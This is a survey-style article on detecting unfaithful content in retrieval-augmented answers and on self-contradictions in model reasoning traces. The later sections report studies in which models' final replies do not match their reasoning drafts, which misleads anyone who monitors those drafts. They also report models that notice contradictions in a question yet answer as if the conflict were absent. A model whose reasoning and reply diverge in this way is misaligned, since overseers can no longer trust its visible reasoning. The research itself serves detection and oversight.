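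Like context-aware decoding, FRANQ needs access to the model's token probabilities. When it matters whether an unsupported claim is true, a system could search for evidence instead, though this takes more resources.

#### Choosing a standard

The strict standard suits applications where documents such as company policies, contracts and patient records are the authority. It also suits any answer with citations, since a reader who follows a citation expects to find the claim there. For such systems, *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) proposes a test with "canary" questions, whose answers are deliberately absent from the documents. If the system answers one anyway, it has drawn on its memory, which the test counts as a violation.

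Fadeeva and colleagues' standard makes more sense for general questions about science, history or technology, where retrieved pages are only one source of knowledge and the user mainly wants a correct answer. It also works better when the documents are unreliable. When the researchers planted false details in half of the retrieved passages, AlignScore helped little, because an answer that repeated a planted error was still faithful to the passages. FRANQ did much better once it also used the model's memory to judge the claims the passages supported.

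A system can also record both verdicts. It could block claims that the documents contradict, and keep claims that are unsupported but probably true, labeling them as not from the documents. In the shop's case, the system should remove the claim about free returns, because only the shop's own documents could show that it is true.

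## Detecting unfaithful words with trained classifiers and model internals

Checking an answer claim by claim usually takes several calls to a language model, and each verdict covers a whole claim even if only one word in it is wrong. Some detectors instead score every word of the answer. Others look inside a language model for signs that it relied on its memory instead of the documents. Many of these detectors cost far less to run than a model judge. A trained classifier needs only the documents, the question and the answer. Methods that examine the calculations of the model that wrote the answer need a copy of that model, so they can't be used with models available only through a company's servers.

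### Marking the words at fault

Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, trained a small classifier to label each token of an answer as supported or hallucinated. They started from ModernBERT, an encoder, which is a language model that turns a text into vectors instead of continuing it. The detector works in three steps:

1. It takes the documents, the question and the answer as a single text of up to 4,096 tokens.
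2. For each token of the answer, it calculates the probability that the token is hallucinated.
3. It joins neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into a span.

If the shop's chatbot writes "within 30 days" instead of 14, the detector should highlight "30". The classifier learned from RAGTruth's marked spans to predict only whether a token is unfaithful, not whether the error is a conflict or a baseless claim.

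The larger version of LettuceDetect has 396 million parameters and processes 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor. On RAGTruth's test answers, it caught 78.1% of the unfaithful ones with a precision of 80.4%, for an F1 of 79.2%. GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt reached an F1 of 63.4%, and a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached 83.9%. LettuceDetect's F1 ranged from 88.5% on business descriptions to 59.7% on news summaries, partly because errors are far more common in the business descriptions. The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo favours the classifier because it learned the annotators' standard from thousands of examples. The annotators missed many errors, so the classifier has probably learned to miss some of the same ones.

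*Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, from August 2026, uses the same encoder in another way. Its premise is that if one hides a word of a faithful answer, the documents usually contain enough to recover it. The method tests one token at a time:

1. It replaces the token with a mask and gives the encoder the documents and the rest of the answer.
2. The encoder produces a vector for the mask and one for each token in the documents.
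3. The method finds the document token whose vector is most similar to the mask's. This similarity is the confidence score.
4. If the score is below 0.68, the method flags the token. It also shows the matching document token as evidence.

Training on RAGTruth raised the scores of faithful spans and lowered those of unfaithful ones. The method matches words in the answer to words in the source, and these matches can help a human reviewer. In one answer, for example, it matched "found" to "located" in the source. For 77% of 588 faithful words, the best match was either the exact evidence or a word in a relevant sentence.

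The table compares the two methods to a Llama-3.1 8B model that the researchers trained to list unfaithful spans. The scores are calculated at the character level.

| Detector | Task | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | Question answering | 66.9% | 62.1% | 64.4% |
| Evidence alignment | Question answering | 40.9% | 82.7% | 54.8% |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1 | Question answering | 45.0% | 35.6% | 39.8% |
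| LettuceDetect | Summaries | 60.2% | 35.5% | 44.6% |
| Evidence alignment | Summaries | 42.8% | 38.0% | 40.3% |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1 | Summaries | 64.1% | 37.9% | 47.6% |

On question answering, evidence alignment finds more of the unfaithful text than the other two detectors, but 59% of the text it flags is faithful. It doesn't have this advantage on summaries, where all three detectors miss more than 60% of the unfaithful text.

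### Why contradictions escape

The alignment method's recall was much higher for baseless text (75.8% when evident, 82.9% when subtle) than for conflicts (15.8% when evident, 18.3% when subtle).

A contradiction usually concerns something the documents discuss, so the words around it closely resemble a passage in the source. In one example, a pharmacists' association in the source opposed laws requiring or prohibiting pharmacists' participation in executions, but in the answer it had "urged" laws prohibiting it. The method matched "urged" to the right place in the source but gave it a score of 0.787, so the error was not detected.

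The mask makes this worse because it hides the word in question, so the score depends only on the documents and the rest of the answer. If "urged" and "opposed" are single tokens, both would get the same score in that sentence. Likewise, the method can't tell "30 days" from "14 days" if only the number differs. A baseless claim is easier to catch because it often runs to several words, so the words around the mask don't match the documents either. A second check could compare the hidden word with its match in the source.

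The method's recall fell from 82.7% in question answering to 38.0% in summaries, partly because the mix of errors differed. Conflicts make up 7.5% of the unfaithful characters in the question-answering set and 34% in the test summaries. If the method had caught each type of error as often in summaries as in question answering, its recall on summaries would have been about 63%, so the mix accounts for a little under half of the drop. Most of the rest occurred because the method also caught a smaller share of the baseless errors in summaries.

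A detector that does receive the word as input can have a similar weakness. Kaman (2026), in *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion*, tested an entailment classifier on 1,350 RAGTruth answers. Its AUROC was 0.806 for subtle baseless content but 0.666 for evident conflicts. This is surprising, since such classifiers have a class for contradiction. It may be because the classifier compared each sentence with several chunks of the source and kept only the most favourable result, which could hide a contradiction in another chunk.

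Kaman also combined the classifier's output with the generating model's confidence and its agreement across ten more answers to the same prompt. This raised the overall AUROC from 0.767 to 0.793, although averaging the three signals gave 0.787. The combination ranks pairs of related words by risk. A reviewer who checked the riskiest 20% would find 60% of the unfaithful pairs.

*Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) tested resemblance to the source more directly. Its method links a sentence in an answer to a retrieved passage if their vectors are similar enough, and treats unlinked sentences as suspect. Unfaithful answers had slightly weaker links than faithful ones for three Llama-2 models, as expected, but slightly stronger links for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B. One GPT-4 answer about cleaning under a laptop's keys included a step that the passages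 didn't support, but it got a perfect score because its wording followed them closely.

The evidence for this reversal is weak. GPT-4's overall error rate was 4.4%, so its 146 test answers would include only about six unfaithful ones, and the reversal disappears under a stricter similarity threshold. But the method also performed close to chance on the Llama-2 models, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.54. Resemblance to the source is therefore a poor sign of faithfulness, even for models whose errors resemble the source less.

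### Separating copying from memory

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause of an error inside the model that wrote the answer. Almost all current language models are transformers, which keep a vector for each token, called its hidden state, and update it layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads add information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then updates the hidden state further. Earlier research had linked some heads to copying from the prompt and the feed-forward networks to recalling facts from training.

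ReDeEP calculates a context score for each attention head and a memory score for each feed-forward network, at every token of the answer:

1. For the context score, it picks the 10% of document tokens to which the head gives the most weight.
2. It averages the final hidden states of those tokens and measures how similar the average is to the hidden state of the answer token. A high score suggests that the model used what the head found.
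3. For the memory score, it converts the hidden state into next-token probabilities just before and just after the feed-forward network.
4. It measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. If "30" jumps from 20% to 60% at this point, the network has probably added something from memory.

The two scores are then combined:

hallucination score = *α* × sum of memory scores − *β* × sum of context scores

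The sums include only the heads and networks whose scores correlated with hallucination in training data. A regression sets *α* and *β*. The average over all tokens is the score for the whole answer. A second version of ReDeEP compares chunks of text instead of single tokens.

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher average context scores in faithful answers than in unfaithful ones. When the researchers disturbed the copying heads or amplified the late feed-forward networks while the model processed faithful answers, those answers became less likely. The same changes elsewhere had a smaller effect, which supports a causal role for both parts. Further analysis suggested that the heads often attend to the right passage but the model loses the information before it writes the word.

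ReDeEP detects unfaithful answers with only moderate accuracy. The better of its two versions had an AUROC of 0.746 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.729 for the best competing method. The scores were 0.824 and 0.809 for Llama-2-13B, and 0.752 and 0.709 for Llama-3-8B. For Llama-2-7B, the chunk version caught 81.0% of unfaithful answers, with an F1 of 71.9%. Kaman counts 226 unfaithful answers among that model's 450 test answers, so flagging every answer would give an F1 of 66.9%. The published scores imply that ReDeEP flagged about 283 answers, 100 of them wrongly.

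The context score also measures similarity. A wrong number may be close to the right one in the model's vectors, so a contradiction could still get a high context score. The memory score might catch the error if it came from the model's memory, but it helps less if the model misread the document.

### Comparing hidden states with and without the documents

ReDeEP examines the model that wrote the answer. *CORTEX* has a separate open model process the finished answer, so it also works on answers from closed models. It makes two passes over the same text:

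1. The open model processes the question, the documents and the answer, and the software records the final hidden state of each answer token.
2. The model processes the question and answer again without the documents.
3. For each token, the software subtracts the second hidden state from the first. The difference shows how much the documents changed the model's representation of that token.
4. It also calculates how much of this change could have come through earlier words in the answer, and subtracts that part. Later words may depend on the documents only through an earlier statement.
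5. A small neural network, trained on marked spans, converts both results into a probability that the token is hallucinated.
6. A smoothing step adjusts each probability to agree better with its neighbours, since annotators usually mark several words in a row.

With Qwen3-8B as the open model, CORTEX reached an average precision of 0.594 at finding unfaithful tokens in RAGTruth's question-answering set, compared with 0.458 for the best competing method that uses internal representations. The simple difference from step 3 scored 0.473 by itself. Correcting for earlier words raised this to 0.534, and smoothing raised it to 0.594. CORTEX had less of an advantage at judging whole answers, and with Llama-3.1-8B it scored lower than its main competitor (0.689 versus 0.733).

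Smoothing could hide short errors, such as a contradiction that consists of a single wrong number. At the setting used for tokens, the formula assumes a 99.3% chance that each token has the same label as its neighbour. If one token scores 0.9 in the middle of a long run of tokens at 0.1, smoothing reduces its score to less than 0.001. RAGTruth's question-answering set would hardly reveal the problem, because more than 92% of its unfaithful text is baseless rather than contradictory. A team that cares about wrong figures should test CORTEX on them with and without smoothing.

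### Measuring distance and tracing influence

Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, reduce the check to one distance. They average the hidden states of the answer's most distinctive words, taken from the middle or later layers of the model that wrote it. A separate embedding model turns the documents into another vector, and a fitted formula converts this to the same format. If *d* is the difference between the two vectors, the distance is:

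*D* = √(*d*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *d*)

Σ records how much such differences normally vary in each direction. A difference of 2 counts as 1 in a direction where differences usually vary by 2, but as 4 where they vary by 0.5. The method flags an answer if *D* exceeds a threshold.

On medical questions answered by Llama-3-8B, the check had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.948 for GPT-4o as a judge. The check took 0.77 milliseconds, while the judge took more than five seconds. In a harder test, contradictions were the easiest errors to find, with AUROCs above 0.98. The lowest AUROCs, between 0.82 and 0.86, were for questions that needed two documents when one was missing.

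This is the opposite of the alignment method's pattern, but the researchers introduced these errors deliberately. In the main test, they kept the question and replaced the documents with contradictory ones. Altered documents may differ from real ones in ways that the fitted formula can detect without comparing any claims. Without that formula, the AUROC was only 0.648. The 2,000 medical test items also came from 800 questions, so versions of the same question may have appeared in both the calibration and test sets. Some labels look doubtful too. In one published example, the evidence stated only that researchers had evaluated a therapy in 100 patients, and the answer claimed that it reduced mortality. The method seems right to have flagged the answer, but the paper lists this as a false positive.

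Attribution graphs show which passages influenced each part of an answer. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) work backwards through the model from each generated token and divide its score among all the earlier tokens. They group the results into fragments of roughly a sentence or a line, and link each fragment of the answer to those that influenced it most. Unfaithful fragments tend to depend more on the answer's own earlier text and less on the documents. A fine-tuned version of AlignScore then classifies each fragment as faithful or unfaithful, given its sources.

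The F1 was 76.6% on RAGTruth answers by Llama-2-7B and 81.8% on those by Llama-2-13B. Flagging everything would give about 68% and 57%, and an earlier method based on the same kind of tracing scored 73.5% and 75.9%. It is unclear how much the graph contributes, since AlignScore can judge a fragment from the text alone. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the tracing is slow because every generated token requires a calculation through the whole model.

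### Scoring sentences with the documents removed

A simpler test needs only word probabilities. If a sentence depends on a document, it should become less likely when the document is removed from the prompt. Context-aware decoding uses this contrast to choose words, and Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, uses it to find unsupported sentences. An open model scores the finished answer twice, and the method calculates for each sentence:

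gap = average log-probability with documents − average log-probability without documents

Suppose the sentence "Members have 21 days to return shoes" averages −0.5 with the shop's policies in the prompt and −2.5 without them. The gap of 2.0 suggests that the policies support the sentence. If "Returning the shoes is free" rises only from −1.3 to −1.2 when the policies are added, the gap is 0.1 and the method flags it. The method could still miss this error if the policies mention free membership, since that mention could make "free" more likely.

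Scoring each sentence separately gave an AUROC of 0.745 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.690 when every sentence received the score of its whole answer. Bouke also trained a small classifier that combines the gap with related measures, perplexity (how unlikely the text is overall) and length. The table compares both versions with trained verifiers and a model judge. All figures are AUROCs for single sentences, and the scorer and judge are different models with 14 billion parameters each.

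| Detector | RAGTruth | Meeting summaries | Short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap alone | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Gap with other measures | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| Entailment classifier | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Model judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The gap performs worst on short answers to factual questions. The scoring model may have learned such an answer in training, so removing the document changes little even if the answer is faithful. A faithful sentence can also look unfaithful if the question or the earlier part of the answer makes it easy to predict.

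On RAGTruth, the trained combination detected contradictions about as well as baseless claims, with AUROCs of 0.777 and 0.770. One likely reason is that the method scores the actual word. A policy that gives 14 days makes "14" more likely and "30" less likely, however similar the two sentences are. So not every low-compute detector shares the alignment method's weakness. But these results are for the combination, so they don't show that the gap alone detects both types equally well.

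The method can also suggest which passage supports a sentence by removing one passage at a time and finding which removal causes the largest drop. Three annotators judged 120 passages suggested this way for faithful sentences, and 82.5% of them supported the sentence fully or in part.

### Cost, new models and planted errors

The table shows what each method needs. "Marked answers" are training examples in which someone has labelled the unfaithful spans.

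| Method | Calculation | Labelled data | Works on closed models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | One pass of a small encoder | Thousands of marked answers | Yes |
| Evidence alignment | One encoder pass per answer token | Thousands of marked answers | Yes |
| ReDeEP | Attention and hidden states of the generating model | Labelled answers from that model | Not as tested |
| Attribution graphs | A backward calculation for each generated token | Labelled answers | Not as tested |
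| LatentAudit | Hidden states of the generating model | About 200 labelled answers | Not as tested |
| CORTEX | Two passes of an open model | Thousands of marked answers | Yes |
| Context sensitivity | Two passes of an open model | A sample to set the threshold | Yes |

With a scoring model of 1.5 billion parameters, the gap takes about one forty-seventh of the judge's computation and has an AUROC of 0.717 on RAGTruth. MiniCheck reaches 0.831 with only about 1.7 times as much computation as the gap. MiniCheck is therefore the better choice for English text, where it is already available, while the gap is more useful where no trained verifier exists. Bouke found that adding the sensitivity measures improved the weaker verifiers but not the judge or MiniCheck with the full documents.

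When a company changes the model behind its chatbot, a detector that examines that model must be recalibrated. ReDeEP's relevant heads and networks have to be identified again, and LatentAudit needs a new layer, formula and threshold. LettuceDetect and CORTEX can run unchanged, but they were trained on errors from models released in 2023. If newer models make fewer and subtler errors, closer to the wording of the source, the old training examples will not represent those errors well.

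LatentAudit also performs worse when its settings are calibrated on a different subject. On general questions, its AUROC was 0.928 with settings calibrated on those questions and 0.916 with settings calibrated on medical questions. On medical questions, its AUROC fell from 0.942 to 0.902 when it used the settings for general questions.

Developers often use planted errors when they have no labelled answers for a new language or subject. For example, *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) used LettuceDetect's software to generate wrong answers with the errors already marked, then trained detectors on them for languages including Danish and Icelandic, which LettuceDetect had not covered. This saves much labelling, but such a detector may learn to recognize the generator's style of error, as the one trained on HaluEval probably did.

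Belikova and Rykov argue that a score depends on both the detector and the benchmark, and that scores from different benchmarks are comparable only if the labels, units and measures are similar enough. LatentAudit scored 0.942 on whole answers with planted contradictions, while the gap scored 0.745 on single sentences with natural errors, so these scores don't show which detector is better. A team choosing between them would have to run both on the same answers from its own system and count conflicts and baseless claims separately.

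## How reasoning contradicts itself and its answer

A checker can compare a RAG answer with fixed documents. To check a reasoning trace for consistency, it has to compare parts of the model's output with each other, and the model may have retracted some of them along the way.

### Errors and revisions

Suppose a shop gives members 25% off, and someone asks what a member pays for an £80 jacket. The right answer is £60. The table shows three kinds of error and one harmless correction that a careless checker could mistake for an error.

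| Case | Example | Error? |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid step | "Members get 25% off, so everyone else pays full price." | Yes, because other customers may have discounts too |
| Two steps that cannot both hold | "The discount is £20", and later "taking off the £15 discount leaves £65" | Yes |
| Explicit revision | "The discount is £15. No, a quarter of 80 is 20, so it is £20." | No |
| Answer mismatch | The trace ends with "a member pays £60", but the reply gives £65. | Yes |

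*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) counts backtracking and unresolved contradictions separately. A step counts as backtracking if the model explicitly identifies an error in its earlier reasoning and changes direction. A step counts as an unresolved contradiction if a later step contradicts it and the model does not resolve the conflict.

Under the stricter definition in *Beyond Correctness* (2026), two passages contradict each other only if they concern the same thing under the same conditions, cannot both be true, and the response still asserts both. For example, "The jacket costs £80" and "the jacket costs £60" do not contradict each other if one is the price before the discount. A mismatch with the final answer also counts as a contradiction if the response derives one result, never retracts it, and gives another as its answer.

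A raw count of contradictions can mislead because it includes those the model resolved. *Know When to Stop* (2026) tested DASH, a training method meant to reduce overthinking. On AIME 2024 competition problems, traces contained 24% more contradictions after the training, yet accuracy rose by 3.1 percentage points. The paper attributes this to the model detecting and fixing more of its own errors. On the easier Minerva Math problems, contradictions fell by 13% and accuracy rose by 4.1 points.

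### Is every invalid deduction a contradiction?

A deduction is invalid if its premises could be true while its conclusion is false. It contradicts its premises only if the premises and the conclusion cannot all be true. The shop could give members 25% off and charge everyone else full price, so the step in the table is invalid but not contradictory. Similarly, a baseless claim in a RAG answer lacks support in the retrieved text but, unlike a conflict error, does not contradict it.

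In mathematics, an invalid inference often also contradicts the premises. In Huang and colleagues' example, x = 3 does not follow from 2x = 8 and also contradicts it. The same is true of any wrong value for a quantity that the premises determine. In arguments about people, causes or documents, the premises usually allow more than one conclusion, so an invalid inference can be consistent with everything before it.

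A trace can also contradict itself without taking an invalid step. If a question states that a couple file their taxes jointly and later that they file separately, valid deductions from the two statements can lead to two different tax bills.

A detector that looks only for contradictions will therefore miss many invalid steps, and one that looks only for invalid steps will miss some contradictions. To find an invalid step, a detector checks whether the earlier text justifies it. To find a contradiction, it has to compare steps that may be far apart, and a trace of 50 steps contains 1,225 pairs. Even comparing every pair misses some contradictions. For example, "The parcel comes on Monday or Tuesday", "it doesn't come on Monday" and "it doesn't come on Tuesday" are inconsistent only when taken together. After finding a contradiction, the detector still has to check whether the model resolved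 it. To find an answer mismatch, it needs both the trace and the reply.

### An early study of self-contradictory reasoning

Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*, used a much broader definition of contradiction. They gave three models short sentences with an ambiguous pronoun and asked whom it referred to, along with the reasoning. They then sorted the faulty responses into three types:

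- **Type 1, correct reasoning with a wrong answer.** A guard was a fan of a writer "because he was the best at writing romantic novels". The model reasoned that the guard admired the writer's novels, then answered that "he" was the guard.
- **Type 2, wrong reasoning with a correct answer.** An attendant kept raising his voice with customers. The model correctly answered that "his" referred to the attendant, but argued partly from the fact that "his" is a male pronoun, which doesn't settle the question.
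- **Type 3, reasoning that contradicts itself.** A cleaner got mad at a farmer "because she brought lots of dirt". The model first wrote that the farmer had brought the dirt, then concluded that "she" was the cleaner.

Type 2 doesn't have to contain a contradiction. The argument about the male pronoun is weak, but it doesn't contradict the answer or any other step.

The table gives the share of responses that fell into any of the three types when the models answered first and explained afterwards. Each cell shows the rate without examples in the prompt, then with six worked examples. Each rate comes from 50 questions, so a single response changes it by two percentage points.

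| Model | WinoBias | WinoGender | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 28%, 32% | 60%, 26% | 30%, 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 48%, 50% | 42%, 26% | 24%, 26% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10%, 10% | 12%, 2% | 6%, 4% |

Few of these responses were contradictory in the strict sense. In a larger set of WinoBias questions, Liu and colleagues found 325 faulty responses by GPT-3.5, but their published proportions imply that only about one was Type 3. About three-quarters of the 325 were circular arguments, which assumed the answer to prove it. For Mistral 7B, roughly 35 of 276 faulty responses were Type 3. The rates in the table are therefore better read as rates of bad reasoning than of contradiction.

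The researchers also asked GPT-4 to find the faulty responses. On GPT-3.5's answers to WinoBias questions that go against social stereotypes, GPT-4 reached an F1 of 52.2%, while four computer science students averaged 66.7% on a sample of 150. Flagging every response as faulty would have scored slightly higher than GPT-4, at about 54%, because 129 of the 353 responses were faulty. The method also used the answer key to separate Type 1 from Type 2, and a detector in a live product wouldn't have an answer key. GPT-4 is now old, but the students' score suggests that the categories were hard to apply.

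### Inserting steps and changing conclusions

In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) edited the drafts that reasoning models write before they reply, to see whether later text took account of the change. They tested six open models on two multiple-choice sets, very difficult science questions from GPQA and easier factual questions from MMLU.

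In one experiment, researchers inserted a misleading step into the model's draft. The step restated the answer options incorrectly. Some versions moved every option to the next letter, so the text of option A appeared under B. Others added a mistake to the option the draft had chosen. The model then continued the draft from the inserted step.

A trial counted as a success if the model either explicitly corrected the inserted step and kept its original conclusion, or followed the step and changed its conclusion to match. If it did neither, for example by continuing to its original conclusion without comment, the draft contained an unresolved contradiction.

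A second experiment altered the conclusion at the end of a draft and tested whether the reply gave the altered answer. The table shows average rates for both experiments. The R1 models are smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Inserted step handled consistently, GPQA | Same, MMLU | Reply matches altered conclusion, GPQA | Same, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 45.5% | 57.2% | 39.7% | 78.3% |
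| R1-8B | 46.1% | 49.2% | 43.5% | 57.3% |
| R1-14B | 55.0% | 64.8% | 46.4% | 64.6% |
| R1-32B | 57.8% | 68.0% | 40.8% | 81.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 58.1% | 65.6% | 19.5% | 13.4% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 55.9% | 68.2% | 29.9% | 49.6% |

The models handled an inserted step better if it was phrased as backtracking, such as a decision to recheck the options. Averaged over the six models, the success rate on GPQA was 60% for backtracking steps and 46% for steps phrased as ordinary continuations. On MMLU the rates were 70% and 54%, but the whole advantage came from the shifted letters. When the step added a mistake to the chosen option, both phrasings scored about 68%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that backtracking prompts the model to re-examine its reasoning, whereas the model may overlook an ordinary step and continue as before. Another possible reason is that some models had already settled on an answer.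 Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* that models often keep writing after that point.

The low rates in the second experiment don't necessarily show a fault. The altered conclusion conflicted with the reasoning before it, so a model that ignored that conclusion may have recovered the right answer. But anyone monitoring the model by reading the end of its draft would have expected a different reply. Skywork-OR1 is R1-32B trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Its replies matched the altered conclusion less often than R1-32B's on both sets of questions.

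The reply can also contain new reasoning. In one case, a draft about Tunisia ended with answer B, 39%. QwQ-32B replied B when it had to answer immediately, but when it could explain first, it wrote that 39% was inconsistent with the data and replied A. On GPQA, four of the six models changed their answer about 30% of the time depending on whether they could write an explanation. A check for mismatched answers should therefore cover any explanation in the reply as well as the draft.

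As with planted errors, these rates don't show how often the problem occurs naturally.

### Why errors persist

A model that reconsiders its work doesn't always improve it. In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning traces that ended in a hallucinated answer with traces that ended in a correct one. The traces were about internet standards, a subject with precise documents to check claims against. In one set of questions without planted errors, the hallucinated traces contained 9.3 explicit reflections on average, compared with 4.4 in the correct ones. The hallucinated traces were longer, but they also had almost 50% more reflections per claim. They contained more than twice as many phrases like "but wait".

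The researchers interpret this as evidence that reflection reinforces errors. A simpler explanation is that harder questions cause both more hesitation and more mistakes. Either way, a detector shouldn't treat frequent self-checking as a sign that a trace is sound.

A second set of questions contained about three false statements each. In the traces that ended in a hallucination, the model corrected or rejected 74% of these statements. Lu and colleagues found that it sometimes recognized a statement as false but still invented supporting details that fitted the question. A trace can therefore contradict its own correction, so a checker has to confirm that the model kept to it.

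They also edited traces at or after the point where an error arose, then let the model continue. The model accepted 71.8% of the edits, but only 22.5% of the cases ended with the hallucination reversed. Earlier edits had more effect than later ones. In one trace, the model dropped the wrong claim after the edit but made other errors later and still gave a wrong answer. In another, the edit led the model to correct a further mistake by itself and reach the right answer. Repairing the first bad step therefore does not guarantee a good answer, and the new continuation needs its own check.

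Salimi and colleagues found that models also tended to keep their answers when evidence arrived gradually. Eight models tried to identify the group behind a cyberattack from 15 to 25 pieces of evidence, given over four to six turns. In 78.5% of 400 episodes, the model named the same group at every turn. Only about 79 final answers were correct, so in more than half of the episodes the model repeated one wrong name throughout. In seven episodes, the model's first answer was wrong and its last was right. The researchers had turned off or minimized the models' reasoning for this test, so the models may revise better when they can reason at length.

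In the same project, models wrote reasoning traces for 21 other datasets, most of which asked for the best explanation of some evidence. Unresolved contradictions were more common in traces with wrong answers, even among the first steps. Salimi and colleagues call this the earliest sign of an eventual error, but a detector couldn't use it as an early warning, because under their definition an early step counts as contradicted only if something the model writes later conflicts with it. A model judge identified the contradictions, and the researchers didn't test its accuracy systematically.

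### Contradictions in the question

Some traces go wrong because the question itself contains incompatible facts. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested this in November 2026 with 16 open models. Each problem consisted of meaningless names linked by rules:

1. If A then B, if B then C, and so on up to F.
2. A holds.
3. C is false.
4. Is F true?

The first two rules make C true, which contradicts the third line. The models could answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate", and only "Indeterminate" counted as correct.

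Six of the seven instruction-tuned models, which answer without long reasoning, scored zero on the contradictory problems. The seventh, Mistral Small 3.2, was right once in 320 attempts. The seven models usually followed the rules and answered "True". Yet all seven had perfect scores on contradiction-free chains of up to 128 steps. The nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5% on the contradictory problems.

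The effect of the contradiction's position varied by model. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% when the contradiction came last and 55% when it came first. Two larger reasoning models did better when it came first.

The zeros don't prove that the models failed to notice the contradiction. The prompt had no instruction to answer "Indeterminate" if the rules conflicted, and Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the result may reflect how a model understood the labels. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, so "True" is a defensible answer. The instruction-tuned models also had an output limit of 128 tokens, compared with at least 6,144 for the reasoning models.

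Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, distinguished noticing a contradiction from acting on it. They made 108 contradictory problems by adding a conflicting fact to some of a set of 91 American tax problems. In one, Alice and Bob file both jointly and separately. The prompt told the models to return an empty answer if the facts didn't determine the tax.

GPT-5 mini, Qwen3.7-Plus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 each solved about 90% or more of the original problems. On the contradictory versions, each returned an empty answer at most 15% of the time. In 63% to 76% of cases, they gave the answer to the original problem, as if the added fact weren't there. When asked only whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, the same models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions.

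The models could therefore detect most of the conflicts, but their answers didn't reveal them. By contrast, when a required figure was missing, the four models almost never gave the original answer. Sadowski and Chudziak then asked the consistency question in a separate call and withheld the answer whenever the model reported a contradiction. Across all six models they tested, this caught 70% to 83% of the contradictory cases and lowered accuracy on the original problems by at most 5.1 percentage points.

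Checking the trace alone could miss this kind of error. If the model picks "separately" without mentioning the conflict and reasons correctly from there, the steps agree with each other and with the answer, so the checker has to read the question too. The tax study recorded only final answers, so it can't show how often the models wrote about the conflict before ignoring it.

### Mismatch across languages

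A model's reasoning may support its answer less reliably in some languages than in others. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, tested six open models on multiple-choice questions about history, politics and general facts in six languages. Their method works in four steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning and gives an answer.
2. Another model translates the response into English if necessary.
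3. The researchers remove the final answer from the trace.
4. A model judge reads the question and the remaining reasoning, and picks the answer they support.

If the judge's choice differs from the model's answer, the trace counts as inconsistent. The table averages the published results over the six models.

| Language | Correct answers | Inconsistent traces | Inconsistent when the answer is wrong |
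|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.8% | 2.4% | 9.7% |
| Spanish | 84.7% | 3.1% | 12.3% |
| Ukrainian | 82.1% | 3.6% | 13.9% |
| Arabic | 79.7% | 4.9% | 18.2% |
| Hindi | 78.2% | 6.2% | 21.4% |
| Korean | 79.6% | 10.9% | 22.5% |

Comparing accuracy alone would have missed much of the difference between languages. Korean and Arabic had almost the same accuracy, but Korean had more than twice as many inconsistent traces. Ovalle and colleagues emphasize that the rate of inconsistent traces was at least twice as high in languages with non-Latin scripts. Script probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the rate for Ukrainian, which is written in Cyrillic, was much closer to that for Spanish than to that for Korean.

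Reasoning at greater length may help. Qwen3-32B with thinking turned on had a lower rate than the ordinary version in five languages and a nearly identical rate in Ukrainian. The rate fell from 2.2% to 0.9% in English and from 9.8% to 8.5% in Korean.

The method has several weaknesses. A translation error could make sound reasoning appear to support another answer, which would raise the rate in every language except English. The judge, Llama 4 Scout, was also one of the models tested, and it agreed with the human consensus on only 62.5% of 24 traces. The judge may sometimes have picked the correct option from memory, regardless of the reasoning. It would then miss bad reasoning when the model's answer was correct and overstate inconsistency when the answer was wrong, so the last column is particularly uncertain.

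A trace can count as inconsistent in this study even if no two of its steps contradict each other. Unsupported claims and ambiguous facts were the most common errors, ahead of illogical leaps and outright contradictions.

### Rates in current models

No study gives a reliable general rate of unresolved contradictions for the leading models of late 2026. The nearest figures cover a wider or narrower set of problems.

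Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for reasoning traces that didn't lead to the answer given in safety tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and gpt-oss-120b. The share of such traces ranged from 0% to 26%, depending on the test and model. On open-ended moral questions, it was 1.0% for Gemini, 0.9% for DeepSeek and 10% for gpt-oss. On multiple-choice questions about the stages of a model's development, it was 26% for Gemini, 15% for DeepSeek and 7% for gpt-oss.

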